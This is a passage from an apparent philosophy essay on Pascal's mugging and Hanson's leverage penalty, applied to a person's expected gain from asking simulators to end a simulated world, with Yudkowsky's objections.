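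The overall chance in the running example, one in a trillion, is well below 1 in 8 billion, so the penalty doesn't obviously rule out the attempt. She might apply it more strictly, to *q* alone. Only one person can be the one who ends a simulation, so if she has no more influence over the simulators than anybody else, *q* should be at most 1 in 8 billion. This reduces the expected gain from 2.9 days to about 8.8 hours, which is still more than the minute the attempt takes. But the limit applies to all her attempts combined, so if she plans a thousand equally promising ones, each has an expected gain of only about 32 seconds. Most people never try, though, so somebody who does may have more influence than average.

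On this stricter version, a larger population no longer makes an attempt more worthwhile, because *q* falls as fast as *V* rises. The expected gain is at most *s* multiplied by the time the simulation has left to run. With one year left, that is 8.8 hours if *s* is 1 in 1,000, but only about 0.03 seconds if *s* is one in a billion. (Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky applies the penalty to shutdown.)

Critics object that the penalty changes our beliefs to avoid a decision we dislike. They argue that probabilities should describe the world, so if a decision rule gives absurd advice, we should change the rule or our values. Hanson's reason for the penalty is stronger than this objection suggests, because few people ever control the fate of billions.

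Yudkowsky has a different worry, that no evidence could overcome a severe enough penalty. He imagines a mugger who tears open the sky to prove his powers, and a victim who still refuses to believe that five dollars could save so many people. Hanson's reasoning partly avoids this. The penalty exactly offsets the size of the promise, so once the evidence makes the mugger's claim perhaps a billion times more probable, the victim should expect to save about a billion people and should pay. Yudkowsky finds it strange to pay while remaining almost certain that the mugger is lying, and would rather admit that his original probability was wrong.

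With only 8 billion people at stake, ordinary evidence can overcome the leverage penalty. The chance of correctly guessing 33 coin tosses is about 1 in 8.6 billion. If a voice answered her request by correctly predicting the next 33 tosses of her coin, she could reasonably believe that somebody with power over her world was listening. The leverage penalty would then give her little reason to keep quiet, but a bad response from the simulators would be a much more serious danger.
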